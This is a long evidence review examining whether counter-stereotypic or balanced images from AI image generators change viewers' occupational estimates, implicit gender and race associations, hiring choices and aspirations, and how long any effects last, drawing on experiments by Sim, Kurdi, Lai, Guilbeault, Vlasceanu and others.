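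AlDahoul and colleagues found that labelling generated faces as AI-generated or as an artist's work made no significant difference to viewers' estimates, and they conclude that the content alone drives the effect. But neither an artist nor an image model offers a sample of real accountants, so a viewer weighing evidence about the workforce would have reason to ignore both. Pictures with either label moved the estimates, which fits anchoring or a wish to please the researchers at least as well as it fits learning. A comparison with labelled photographs of real workers would be more informative.

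The comparison groups that saw no images are also a problem. In the media experiments, these groups spent about a minute on their survey, while everyone else spent five to ten minutes answering questions about pictures, often including questions about race. Those questions could explain some of the difference in results. Comparing people who saw mixed images with people who saw stereotyped ones is safer, because both did the same tasks. Developers also need this comparison, since users of an image model will see one set of people or another.

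These objections don't show that the effect is unreal. Kay and colleagues found it with a fairly well-disguised design, and a small influence each time could still matter for people who see generated images every day. If every new set of pictures carried the same 7% weight and the effect didn't fade between sets, ten sets would together count for slightly more than a viewer's original estimate, but Kay and colleagues tested only a single exposure.

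## Do counter-stereotypic images weaken stereotypes?

Someone can know roughly how many physicists are women and still associate brilliance with men, so a more accurate estimate doesn't mean a stereotype has weakened. Researchers have tested stereotypes more directly, usually by giving people the Implicit Association Test just after they see or read about people who don't fit the stereotype. The studies most relevant to image generators suggest that counter-stereotypic pictures weaken implicit associations very slightly or not at all, and they found no change in stated beliefs. Some older experiments reported much larger effects, but the most influential of them has replicated poorly.

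### A simulated image generator

Sim and colleagues ran three studies with 1,881 Americans, who thought they were evaluating a prototype image generator. Participants chose prompts one at a time from a menu, saw four pictures for each prompt and said how many looked like real photographs. The researchers had made all the pictures in advance with Stable Diffusion XL, which let them control how many men and women appeared.

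The menu included six occupations that people associate with men, such as physicist and architect, and six that people associate with women, such as nurse and paralegal. In the counter-stereotypic condition, every physicist was a woman and every nurse was a man. In the balanced condition, each set of four showed two women and two men. Study 1 also had two stereotypic conditions, one in which all four pictures showed the expected sex and one in which at least three did. A baseline group saw only pictures of objects. Everyone then took the IAT on gender, brilliance and friendliness.

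In the counter-stereotypic, balanced and fully stereotypic conditions, people saw 24 men and 24 women, and only their jobs differed. The counter-stereotypic condition put women in jobs such as physicist and also put men in jobs such as receptionist. Because the IAT score is relative, a lower score could mean that people linked women more with brilliance or men more with friendliness. Sim and colleagues point out that the link between men and brilliance appears whichever trait the test compares with brilliance, but that doesn't show whether the pictures of women or those of men would cause a change.

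The table shows the average IAT scores. A higher score means a stronger link between men and brilliance, and a positive d means the counter-stereotypic group scored lower than the baseline group.

| | Objects only | Balanced | Counter-stereotypic | Cohen's d, counter-stereotypic against objects (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.29 (0.07 to 0.50) |
| Study 2 | 0.15 | not tested | 0.11 | 0.13 (−0.09 to 0.34) |
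| Study 3 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.08 (−0.29 to 0.14) |

Only Study 1 found a clear reduction. The paper's abstract says that counter-stereotypic pictures also reduced stereotypes more than gender-neutral ones in Study 2, but that difference was not statistically significant. The significant result in Study 2 came from a comparison with a third group, who took the IAT without using the generator (d = 0.21, p = 0.049).

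Balanced pictures had no detectable effect in either study that tested them, and both differences were toward stronger stereotypes. Stereotypic pictures didn't raise scores either. People averaged 0.18 after seeing only the expected sex and 0.15 after seeing it in at least three in four pictures, both slightly below the baseline. Sim and colleagues suggest that most people already link men with brilliance, so a few more pictures of male physicists add little. They note that, by contrast, Guilbeault and colleagues' 2024 study of Google images linked stereotypic search results with stronger bias.

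The Study 1 scores also don't follow the number of women shown in the male-dominated jobs. If each extra woman physicist weakened the stereotype a little, the balanced group should have scored between the stereotypic and counter-stereotypic groups, but it scored higher than every other group. Either only a complete reversal has an effect, or much of the variation between groups is noise.

Comparisons between groups that saw different workers are more useful to a developer. The published averages from Study 1 imply a d of about 0.25 between the counter-stereotypic and fully stereotypic groups. The difference is only about 0.14, and could easily be due to chance, between the counter-stereotypic group and the group that saw stereotypic workers in at least three-quarters of the pictures. That mix is closer to what users of Stable Diffusion would often see.

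In Study 1, participants' stated beliefs did not differ significantly between the five groups, whether measured by ratings of eight statements about gender and genius or by single questions about genius and friendliness.

### What the three studies say together

Sim and colleagues don't combine their results, but the published figures are enough to do so. Weighting each study's d by the number of people in the two groups gives:

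(0.29 × 335 + 0.13 × 346 − 0.08 × 344) ÷ 1,025 ≈ 0.11

The 95% interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −0.01 to 0.23. The effect could therefore be zero or just about "small" by the usual convention, but a much larger one is unlikely, at least for a single session of this kind. The studies don't show whether counter-stereotypic pictures reduce implicit bias.

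An effect of 0.11 would lower the average IAT score by about 0.04, from a baseline of about 0.16. That is nearly a quarter of the average bias, but individual scores vary so much that the change would be hard to notice. A random person who had seen only objects would score higher than a random person who had seen the counter-stereotypic workers about 53% of the time, compared with 58% based on Study 1 alone.

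This estimate is so close to zero that small choices in the analysis change whether its interval includes zero. If we use the group that took only the IAT as the comparison for Study 2, the pooled estimate rises to 0.14, with an interval of about 0.02 to 0.26. The group that saw pictures of objects is the better comparison because all three studies had one and its members did a similar task before the test, but whether the interval includes zero still deserves little weight.

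The simple average also assumes that all three studies estimate the same effect. Their results differ slightly more than would usually happen by chance (p is about 0.05). Allowing the true effect to vary between studies leaves the average at 0.11 but widens the interval to about −0.10 to 0.32.

Sim and colleagues say they are unsure why Study 3 failed. They ran it in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration, and suggest that people may have been too tired of news about diversity programmes and AI to respond. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that chance widened the gap in Study 1. Its baseline group, which saw no workers, scored 0.20, the highest of the four such groups across all the studies. Their average was about 0.17. A somewhat unusual baseline group would account for part of the gap.

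No single study was large enough to settle the question. If the true effect is 0.11, an experiment with 170 people per group has about a 17% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 1,300 people per group.

The paper also reports that counter-stereotypic pictures were particularly effective for older adults and frequent users of image generators. In Study 1, heavier users scored lower after seeing balanced or counter-stereotypic pictures, while age made no difference. In Study 2, the pattern for heavier users was not significant, but age did make a difference, with counter-stereotypic pictures appearing to affect older people more. Women also seemed to respond more than men in Study 2, though the difference was not statistically significant. Each of these patterns appeared in one study but not the other, so they are ideas for future experiments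 and give developers no reason to treat users differently.

Frequent users of image generators also expressed more sexist attitudes in both studies. Sim and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to stereotyped pictures may be the cause. But this is a correlation, and people who used these tools often in 2024 may already have differed from everyone else.

### Why earlier experiments looked more promising

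Much of the optimism about counter-examples goes back to an experiment that Dasgupta and Greenwald published in 2001. University students took what looked like a quiz about famous Americans. All the Black people in it were widely admired, such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Colin Powell, and all the white people were notorious, such as Al Capone and the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. A control group answered questions about flowers and insects. Everyone then took an IAT that measured how readily they linked Black and white names with pleasant and unpleasant words. The students who took the quiz showed a much weaker preference for white people than the control group did (d = 0.94).

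That comparison involved only 33 students, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.7. Larger replications found much smaller effects. *The Surprisingly Limited Malleability of Implicit Racial Evaluations* (Joy-Gaba and Nosek, 2010) reported effects of 0.17 and 0.14. Dasgupta herself later joined Kurdi, Sanchez and colleagues in repeating the original procedure twice, with 1,108 and 360 Americans and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Their paper, *(When) Do Counterattitudinal Exemplars Shift Implicit Racial Evaluations?* (2024), reported effects of 0.02 and −0.04.

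Researchers disagree about what this means for the original result. Kurdi and colleagues argue that it was not necessarily a false positive, because some of Joy-Gaba and Nosek's experiments also produced significant effects. Replication Index's *Why you should not trust IAT researchers* (2024), a critical blog post, replies that those effects were much closer to zero than to the original. The critic has the stronger argument about effect size, because a significant effect of 0.15 does not support one of 0.94. It would, however, be consistent with the small effect that Sim and colleagues may have found.

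Kurdi and colleagues also tried celebrities who were more strongly liked or disliked, in better photographs, but the effect was 0.15 and not significant. They then considered subtyping, which means treating a person who contradicts a stereotype as an exception, so that the stereotype survives. Viewers might have thought of Colin Powell as a celebrity and left their view of Black people in general unchanged. So the researchers replaced the celebrities with photographs of strangers, paired with good or bad deeds. Implicit preferences still didn't shift significantly, so fame probably doesn't explain the result. But viewers can also treat a stranger as an exception, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out subtyping.

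Making the pattern obvious did work in Kurdi and colleagues' last two experiments. They drew attention to race, to whether each person was good or bad, and to the link between the two, and implicit preferences fell significantly. Across all seven experiments, people who could recall the pattern afterwards also showed larger shifts. But pointing out the pattern doesn't work reliably, since one version of the earlier experiment with strangers announced it beforehand and still produced no significant change.

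If noticing a pattern matters, that could help explain why only the fully counter-stereotypic pictures showed any sign of an effect in the studies by Sim and colleagues. Twelve occupations in a row with the expected sexes reversed are easy to notice, whereas balanced sets contain no link between sex and job to notice. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, developers would struggle to change associations without drawing users' attention to the pattern. A user who asks for a physicist is usually thinking about the poster or presentation the picture is for, and sees too few pictures at a time to spot a pattern.

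A larger comparison, *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (Lai et al., 2014), tested 17 procedures for reducing implicit preferences for white people over Black people. Those that used counter-stereotypic individuals were the most effective group, with an average effect size of d = 0.38. But the most effective procedure asked people to imagine, in vivid detail, a white man attacking them and a Black man rescuing them. Another had them play a simulated game of dodgeball with Black teammates against white opponents. These tasks demand far more of people than looking at a picture does, and even they may not change what people say they believe. A follow-up with 6,321 participants, *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2016), tested nine interventions that lowered implicit preferences immediately but didn't change stated ones.

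These older studies of race mostly measured whether people link a group with good or bad things. Sim and colleagues measured a link between gender and a particular trait, which counter-stereotypic images might affect differently. The race studies are therefore better evidence of how easily such effects shrink in larger samples than of the size of any effect on gender stereotypes.

### Pictures of women bricklayers

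Finnegan, Oakhill and Garnham (2015), in *Counter-stereotypical pictures as a strategy for overcoming spontaneous gender stereotypes*, used pictures of people at work and a test other than the IAT. British students saw pairs of words such as "pilot" and "sister" and quickly decided whether both could describe the same person. A pilot can be a sister, but people often reject such pairs because they picture a pilot as a man. Rejecting the pair is a mistake even if most pilots are men, so this task measures an error that the IAT cannot identify.

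Between two rounds of the task, 30 students looked at 24 pictures of people in counter-stereotypic jobs, each with a caption such as one introducing Rebecca, a bricklayer. They answered four questions about each person's salary, hobbies, job satisfaction and personal life. In a second experiment, 34 other students did the same with stereotypic pictures. Accuracy on the pairs that contradict a stereotype changed as follows:

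| Pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-stereotypic | 74.9% | 84.7% |
| Stereotypic | 83.2% | 83.5% |

The students who saw counter-stereotypic pictures gained almost ten points, but their final scores were nearly the same as the other students'. They had started much lower, for no known reason, and had more room to improve. Some of their gain may be regression to the mean. Finnegan and colleagues acknowledge that the different starting points make the result harder to interpret, but still conclude that the pictures helped.

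The pictures also nearly gave away the answers. Half of them showed jobs that appeared in the word task, and someone who has just spent a minute thinking about Rebecca's career knows that a bricklayer can be a sister. Finnegan and colleagues suggest that the pictures may only remind people of things they already know. Such a reminder could help someone reading job applications, but it doesn't mean the underlying stereotype has changed.

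The students' answers about the people in the pictures are rare evidence of how viewers make sense of counter-examples. The students gave women in stereotypic jobs feminine hobbies and men in stereotypic jobs masculine ones, but they gave both men and women in counter-stereotypic jobs roughly neutral hobbies. Finnegan and colleagues doubt that viewers could explain away as many as 24 exceptions, but their result would also fit subtyping. If students think that a woman who lays bricks is unlike other women in her spare time as well, they have little reason to revise their view of women in general.

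### Stories for children

Children might respond more than adults because they have had less time to absorb a stereotype. *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) tested 336 children aged 6 to 11 at a science centre. A researcher read each child two short stories about a boy and a girl who grow up to work in the field they liked at school.

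In one version the girls loved maths and the boys loved reading, in another it was the other way round, and in a neutral version they played tennis or swam. The children in the study then took a simplified IAT that compared how strongly they linked boys and girls with maths and reading.

Children who heard the counter-stereotypic stories averaged 0.02, which is no clear stereotype, against 0.20 for those who heard the stereotypic stories (d = 0.49). Block and colleagues assigned children to these two versions at random, so this is solid evidence that the stories made a difference. It is less clear whether the counter-stereotypic stories weakened the stereotype or the stereotypic ones strengthened it. The neutral group averaged 0.10, significantly below the stereotypic group (d = 0.30) but not significantly above the counter-stereotypic one (d = 0.21). The researchers tested the neutral group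 some months after the others, so chance differences between the children who visited at different times could have affected both comparisons.

If the result holds, it differs from the adult studies in that the stereotypic stories strengthened the stereotype. For a product that children use, avoiding a default that amplifies stereotypes might then matter at least as much as adopting one that counters them. The effect seemed clearer in children under about nine, but the difference between age groups was not statistically significant.

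The stories were also more explicit than a generated picture. They followed named characters from childhood into a career, and the researcher asked questions to check that the children had understood. This makes them more like a bedtime story written by a language model. Block and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Galdi and colleagues gave six-year-olds a picture to colour in. Girls whose picture showed a girl solving a maths problem while a boy failed associated maths with boys less strongly afterwards, but boys showed no such change. The picture also paired a girl's success with a boy's failure, unlike an ordinary picture of a woman mathematician.

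### Why a lower IAT score need not change behaviour

Much of the interest in implicit associations rests on the theory that fast, automatic mental processes guide behaviour when people are hurried, distracted or unaware of what influences them. A manager who sincerely believes in equal treatment might still favour a man because she automatically associates brilliance with men. If so, weakening that association should make her decisions fairer.

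Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) tested this theory in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* by combining 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many procedures changed implicit measures, though often by less than 0.30 standard deviations, and they found signs that the published effects were inflated. The procedures generally produced trivial changes in behaviour.

Forscher and colleagues also tested for mediation, that is, whether the procedures made behaviour fairer or changed stated beliefs by weakening associations. They found no evidence of this for either outcome.

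One possible reason is that implicit associations and behaviour go together only because something else shapes both, such as growing up in a place where few women work in science. A procedure may also change how people perform on the test without changing the association. IAT scores depend partly on skills such as switching between tasks, and people can alter their scores when asked to fake them. Or the association may weaken, but too little or too briefly to affect behaviour. Lai said in Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?* that researchers could not yet tell the competing explanations apart. Most of the studies tested brief interventions, largely on university students, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of exposure.

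Sim and colleagues defend their choice of measure by citing research in which implicit bias correlates with biased behaviour, both among individuals and across regions. The correlation among individuals seems to be weak. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, a 2022 editorial, concludes that the IAT and similar tests predict behaviour poorly and add almost no predictive power beyond self-reports.

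Even if implicit associations influence behaviour, changing them with images would have little effect on it. Suppose implicit associations correlate with hiring decisions at 0.1 and the whole correlation is causal. A shift of 0.11 standard deviations in the association would then move hiring by about 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. Images could still affect behaviour in other ways, for instance by changing whom a manager imagines as a suitable candidate, and the IAT might not detect this.

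## Do images change whom people choose and what they aspire to?

In experiments, pictures change whom people pick for a job, at least when the choice comes minutes later and has no real consequences. These experiments are more useful to a developer than those on implicit associations, because IAT scores predict behaviour poorly. But several test only whether stereotypic pictures do harm, not whether other pictures would do good. There is much less evidence about viewers' own ambitions, and none of the studies below recorded a real job offer, job application or choice of course.

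### Who looks like a financial manager?

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 100 people six photographs at a time, of a white man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. Participants clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager, and did this 100 times with different faces. Half of them then viewed Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers for another 100 rounds, with three pictures shown for 1.5 seconds in each round. The other half viewed abstract fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task.

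White men made up 85% of the generated managers, and women of any race 12%. Most financial managers in the US workforce are women, according to figures that Glickman and Sharot cite, so the model reversed a real majority here rather than just exaggerating one. The table shows the percentage of the time that participants picked each kind of person.

| Person picked | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
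|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 27.3 |
| White woman | 14.9 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Asian man | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Asian woman | 20.2 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| Black man | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Black woman | 11.1 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

Participants favoured white men from the start, choosing them more often than the 16.7% expected by chance. That preference rose by 5.8 percentage points in the group that saw the AI pictures and fell by 1.1 in the other group. The difference is 7 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 13. More than half of the increase came from participants choosing Asian women less often.

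That is a modest change after 300 pictures in two and a half minutes, and participants could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. The question "Who is most likely to be a financial manager?" also measured their beliefs about the world rather than whom they would choose, although someone who answers it differently might also shortlist differently.

Nobody in this experiment saw a proportional, equal or counter-stereotypic set of managers. The experiment therefore shows that a skewed default influences people compared with seeing no pictures of managers, but not that a different default would reverse that effect.

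Glickman and Sharot argue that accurate AI can improve human judgement, but their evidence comes from a task that used moving dots rather than images of people. Participants estimated what percentage of the dots was drifting to the right, and after each estimate they saw an algorithm's answer. One algorithm overstated the percentage by 25 points on average. Participants who worked with it went from overstating the percentage by 0.6 points to overstating it by 2.7, an increase equal to about 8% of the algorithm's error. An algorithm that was always right reduced participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

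The experiment was very different from a proportional default. The accurate algorithm in effect gave participants the correct answer for every display, so they could correct themselves 30 times in a row. A user who sees one woman among five pictured developers gets no such feedback and can't know that the picture was meant to show the actual proportion of women.

Participants in the dots experiment thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. If the same is true of pictures, people won't notice when a default is shifting their judgement.

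### Hiring a wigmaker

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) came closer to testing an actual hiring choice. They picked four trades unfamiliar to most Americans, including peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter), and showed 130 people a mocked-up page of Google image results for each. Some pages had nine men for every woman and others had equal numbers. The nine-to-one ratio came from real searches for "person" in countries such as Hungary and Turkey, and the equal ratio came from the same search in countries such as Iceland and Finland.

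Before seeing any pictures, most participants guessed that a worker in these trades would be a man. Seeing a page with equal numbers of men and women raised the share who said a woman was more likely from about 39% to 58%. After a mostly male page, the share was 31%, which wasn't significantly different from before.

Participants then saw photographs of two applicants, a man and a woman, and had to choose one. The published test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 39% of the time after seeing a page of mostly male pictures and about 64% of the time after seeing a page with equal numbers of men and women. Choices after the equal page were therefore slightly further from an even split than choices after the mostly male one.

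Two follow-up experiments replaced the equal pages with pages showing 70% women. In the first, these pages moved people's idea of the typical worker towards women by about 32 points, while the mostly male pages moved it towards men by about 11. In the second, people were again far more likely to hire a woman after seeing mostly women.

This is some of the best evidence that showing more women can change choices, and the effects are much larger than any in the studies of familiar jobs. That is probably due in large part to the trades being unfamiliar. Someone who has never heard of a lapidary has little to go on except the pictures, while most people already have many other impressions of engineers. The applicants also had no listed qualifications to weigh against the pictures. And a question with only two answers can make a small change of mind look large, because someone whose estimate of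 the share of perukers who are women rises from 49% to 51% will switch from "a man" to "a woman".

The results may apply best to new occupations, which have no settled image yet. The first pictures a model shows of these occupations could shape a stereotype more than the same pictures would change an old one. This is a guess based on four obscure trades, and no actual hiring took place.

In their experiment on age and gender, Guilbeault and colleagues also report an effect on hiring preferences, but the evidence for it is weaker than their abstract suggests. People recommended younger hires for occupations they associated with women (a correlation of 0.58 across 54 occupations), but these people were the control group, who had searched Google for things like apples and guitars. The correlation therefore shows that people link gender and age when they think about hiring, not that pictures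 of workers changed whom anyone would hire.

Images can also affect elections when voters aren't prejudiced themselves, because a voter who would happily elect a woman may still back a man if she thinks other people won't vote for a woman. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, tested part of this in two online experiments with 1,388 people. Search results that underrepresented women or nonwhite politicians led people to underestimate those groups' share of seats by roughly 10 percentage points. People who gave lower estimates also tended to rate such candidates' chances lower and to feel that government was less responsive to people like themselves.

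The pictures in those experiments were more lopsided than Google's actual results. When Rohrbach and colleagues searched for legislatures in 56 countries, women made up about 29% of the people shown for lower chambers, a little above their actual share worldwide. So the experiments are a warning about images that exaggerate women's underrepresentation, but they give no reason to think that a roughly proportional search engine misleads voters.

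Vlasceanu and Amodio, like Rohrbach and colleagues, use mediation analysis to argue that pictures change beliefs, which then change later judgements. In the study of perukers (wigmakers), people's idea of the typical worker accounted for about two-thirds of the pictures' effect on hiring. But the researchers randomised the pictures, not the beliefs. Someone who has just said that a peruker is probably a woman may pick the woman to be consistent, and the analysis would give the same result.

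### Picking from what the model offers

A default can also affect choices without changing anyone's mind, because users can only pick from the pictures they get. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, generated 1,110 images with ChatGPT, Midjourney and the design tool Canva, then ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults. The more stereotypical pictures a set contained, the more likely people were to choose one. Availability and people's existing biases each explained part of this effect. Offering fewer stereotypical pictures reduced both biased choices and biased beliefs.

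The two causes compound. Suppose a user gets four pictures of software developers and is twice as likely to pick any given man as any given woman. Under the amplified default of 2% women, about 1% of the pictures these users choose will show a woman. Under a proportional default of 20%, about 13% will, and under an equal default, about 37%. Apart from the defaults, these numbers are invented, but any preference of this kind will make the pictures users publish more stereotypical than those the model offers. A model developer who wants proportional pictures on posters and websites would have to show women more often than they occur in reality.

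The preference itself is probably real, because Kay and colleagues had already found that people tend to favour image search results where the worker's sex matches the job's stereotype.

Telling users about stereotypes helps only sometimes. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, people who knew about the stereotypes corrected themselves when they considered a stereotype harmful, but kept choosing those they considered harmless. Many users would presumably consider a picture of a male software developer on a slide harmless. If the aim is to change what users select, a notice under the picture is therefore a poor substitute for changing the default.

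Text can sway people more directly than images, because a language model can describe a specific person to them. In the four experiments in *Stereotypical Bias Amplification, and Reversal, in an Experimental Model of Human Interaction*, 782 participants formed first impressions with the help of character descriptions from ChatGPT. Stereotypical descriptions strengthened participants' existing gender stereotypes, while counter-stereotypical ones removed the bias and effectively reversed it.

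Tests found both the benefit and the harm, but counter-stereotypical recommendations spread less well than stereotypical ones. They did better when ChatGPT gave reasons for them. A picture on its own offers neither a recommendation nor reasons, so these results apply more to chatbots that describe people than to image generators. Reversing a bias also still leaves a bias, unless the aim is to offset an opposite one elsewhere.

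### Seeing people like oneself

The studies so far concern how viewers treat others. A girl who sees only male chemists might also draw a conclusion about herself.

*An Image of Society* (2021) reports an experiment in which people saw search results for an occupation with varying shares of women and people of colour, then rated the occupation and their own sense of belonging in it. Both shares affected the ratings, and so did the viewer's race and gender. An average across all viewers can mislead, since the same pictures may make one person feel welcome and put off another. People who feel they would belong in an occupation also may not apply for a job in it.

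Images may affect people's choices and aspirations even when they don't show people. *Gender-Inclusive Design* (Metaxa-Kakavouli, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared two web pages for an introductory computer science course, with identical content but either masculine or neutral styling. The masculine page had a negative effect on young women. A model that shows women in half its pictures of programmers, but always in the same stereotypically masculine office, might therefore lose some of the intended benefit of that balance. Because this study again compared a stereotypical version with a neutral one, it shows that removing a masculine style can help, but not that adding a feminine one would.

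Good, Woodzicka and Wingfield gave 81 school pupils three pages of a chemistry text and then tested them on it, according to Big Think's *To Improve Girls’ Science Scores, Show Them Women Scientists*. The text was the same for everyone, but the photographs showed only men, only women or both. Girls did best with the pictures of women, and outscored the boys. Boys did best with the pictures of men, though not by much.

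Good's explanation is stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when they worry about confirming a negative stereotype of their group. The pupils didn't always remember the sex of the scientists they had seen, so any such worry may have been unconscious.

Published accounts differ on how pupils did with the mixed photographs, the most useful result for judging an equal default. Big Think's writer thought, with some hesitation, that the usual gap between boys and girls remained. *Stereotype threat* (2010), a blog post on Occam's Typewriter, reports no difference between boys and girls in that group. The second account is more likely to be right because it is based on a radio interview with Good, the researcher. Even so, finding no gap among roughly 27 pupils isn't strong evidence that mixed pictures close it.

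The small sample weakens the whole study, which had 52 girls, or about 17 for each version of the text. With groups that small, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which would be an enormous effect for a few photographs. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overestimate its size. This outcome is the least hypothetical in these experiments because the pupils took an actual test, but the test measured how well they understood three pages, not whether any of them wanted to become chemists.

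If the result is real, showing only women in chemistry by default would help girls but put boys at some disadvantage, since pictures of women helped girls and pictures of men helped boys. An average score across both groups would hide this trade-off.

### What a face leaves out

People who hope that pictures will widen ambitions often rely on an analogy with role models. But if a school invites a woman engineer to talk to a class and more girls then choose physics, that doesn't necessarily show that seeing her made the difference, or that a generated picture of a woman engineer would have some of the same effect.

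But the visitor does more than let pupils see a woman who is an engineer. She can describe how she got into engineering, including what nearly stopped her. If she grew up nearby or went to the same school, pupils have a reason to think they could become engineers too. She can answer their questions, and she may tell them facts they didn't know about pay, working hours or required exams, which could change their plans whoever delivered them. Any of these might account for the result.

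Meeting a woman who is an engineer proves to a girl who doubts it that women can become engineers. A photograph of a real woman engineer offers weaker proof, and a generated picture offers none, because the person in it isn't real.

A story like the ones Block and colleagues read to children, even a fictional one, supplies some of what an image leaves out. A language model that writes such a story determines a character's life history as well as their appearance, so its defaults may affect aspirations more than an image model's do. Whether the children's own plans changed is a separate question. More detail also doesn't always help, because a success that seems out of reach can discourage people.

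Researchers could separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the picture. One group of students would read a page of facts about engineering careers with a picture of a man, another would read the same page with a picture of a woman, and a third would see only the picture of the woman. The study would need to measure something like enrolment months later. If the facts accounted for most of the effect, a model could help more girls by answering their questions about engineering well than by changing who appears in its pictures.

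## How long do the effects last?

Almost every result so far comes from a test that people took within minutes of seeing the pictures. Lai et al. noted in 2016 that of 585 studies on changing implicit associations, only 22 measured effects beyond a single session. Nine of those found a lasting change, seven found none and six had mixed results. There is even less evidence on factual estimates. Kay and colleagues left two weeks between their two surveys, but people saw the pictures at the end of the gap, so the design can't show whether the effect fades.

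### Three days after a Google search

The best-known delayed test of images is in *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024). A representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom finished, looked things up on Google. One group searched for images of 22 occupations and uploaded one for each. Another did the same with text from Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated which gender they associated with each occupation, then took an implicit association test (IAT) on the link between men and science and between women and the liberal arts. They took the IAT again three days later.

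On the first test, the image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group (p = 0.005) and 0.05 higher than the text group (p = 0.09). Three days later, the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group, but the text group did not.

This is some evidence that half an hour of searching for pictures of workers, compared with searching for apples, still affects people's implicit scores three days later. It doesn't show that the effect of pictures lasts longer than the effect of text. That would take a direct comparison between the image and text groups, which didn't clearly differ even on the first day. Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results "suggestive" because the scores were less stable across their two studies than people's stated ratings. Participants gave those ratings only during the search task, so nobody knows whether they lasted.

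The experiment also used ordinary Google images, which mostly follow the stereotype, and nobody saw a set that the researchers had balanced or reversed. The effect of a counter-stereotypic picture might fade faster than that of a stereotypic one, because over the next three days the viewer will see more that matches a male engineer than a female one. That is a guess, but it is a reason not to use the three-day result as evidence for a counter-stereotypic default. The result is more direct evidence about the harm of a default that amplifies stereotypes.

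### Ten weeks after one session

Sim and colleagues retested people who had seen counter-stereotypic pictures. About ten weeks after their first study, some of its participants took the IAT again without seeing any more generated images. They report the result only in an online appendix and draw no conclusion from it in the main text.

A retest of this kind could reveal a large lasting effect but would probably miss a small one. Even if everyone in the counter-stereotypic and objects-only groups had come back, the comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.31 standard deviations. The difference on the original day was 0.29, and only some participants returned. Finding no effect after ten weeks would therefore be weak evidence that it had gone.

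### Gone within days

Lai et al. (2016) had a much larger sample, testing nine procedures to reduce implicit racial preferences on 6,321 students. Most of the students returned for a second session, after an average of a little over three days in the first study and about two days in the second. The second study was five times as large as the first. The table shows the effects of six of the procedures, measured as Cohen's d against a control group.

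| Procedure | Same session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining an attack by a white man and rescue by a Black man | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Practising the IAT with admired Black people and notorious white people | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Simulated dodgeball with Black teammates | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Imagining Black friends and white enemies after a nuclear war | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Planning to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 |
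| Following instructions for faking the test | 1.03 | 0.03 |

The interventions in the first four rows used counter-stereotypic individuals. Their effects averaged 0.41 in the first session and about 0.05 in the second. Allowing for their shared control group, the 95% interval for the second average is roughly −0.05 to 0.14, so up to a third of the original effect could have survived. The plan to think "good" did slightly better, but Lai et al. treat that as a probable false positive because there were so many comparisons.

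In the larger study, people who imagined the attack scored 0.58 beforehand and 0.43 at the second session. The control group, who only took the test, went from 0.58 to 0.48, because scores drop with practice. Without the control group, most of the first group's drop would have been mistaken for a lasting improvement caused by imagining the attack.

Lai et al. also checked whether people who came back sooner kept more of the effect. They found no sign of this, which suggests that most of the fading happened within about a day.

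Some of the effect that faded may have come from following instructions rather than from changed associations. In three of the four procedures that used counter-stereotypic individuals, people were told to keep the story, or a rule such as "Black = Good", in mind while they took the test. The second session had no such reminder, and scores went back up just as they did for people who had been faking. Pictures from an image generator come without instructions, so their effects might fade at a different rate. Still, the effect of glancing at a picture seems unlikely to outlast that of a vivid story about being kidnapped.

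### Two and a half hours of television

*Entertainment-education effectively reduces prejudice* (Murrar and Brauer, 2018) reported a very different result from a longer exposure. Both researchers had also worked on the study by Lai et al. They showed 193 white Americans six episodes of a sitcom in one sitting. Half watched *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, about Muslims in a small Canadian town, and half watched *Friends*, which has an all-white cast. To disguise the purpose, the experimenter said the study was about viewing habits and had people draw the name of their show from an envelope. Four to six weeks later, 154 of them answered some of the questions again.

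The main measure was how much more warmly people felt towards white people than towards Arabs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Sitcom | Before | Straight after | 4 to 6 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends* | 12.7 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| *Little Mosque on the Prairie* | 11.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

The gap between the two groups was 8.0 points straight after the episodes and 6.9 points at the follow-up, so about 86% of it remained. The difference in IAT scores fell only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.14. Its p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.074, largely because about a third fewer people took the second test.

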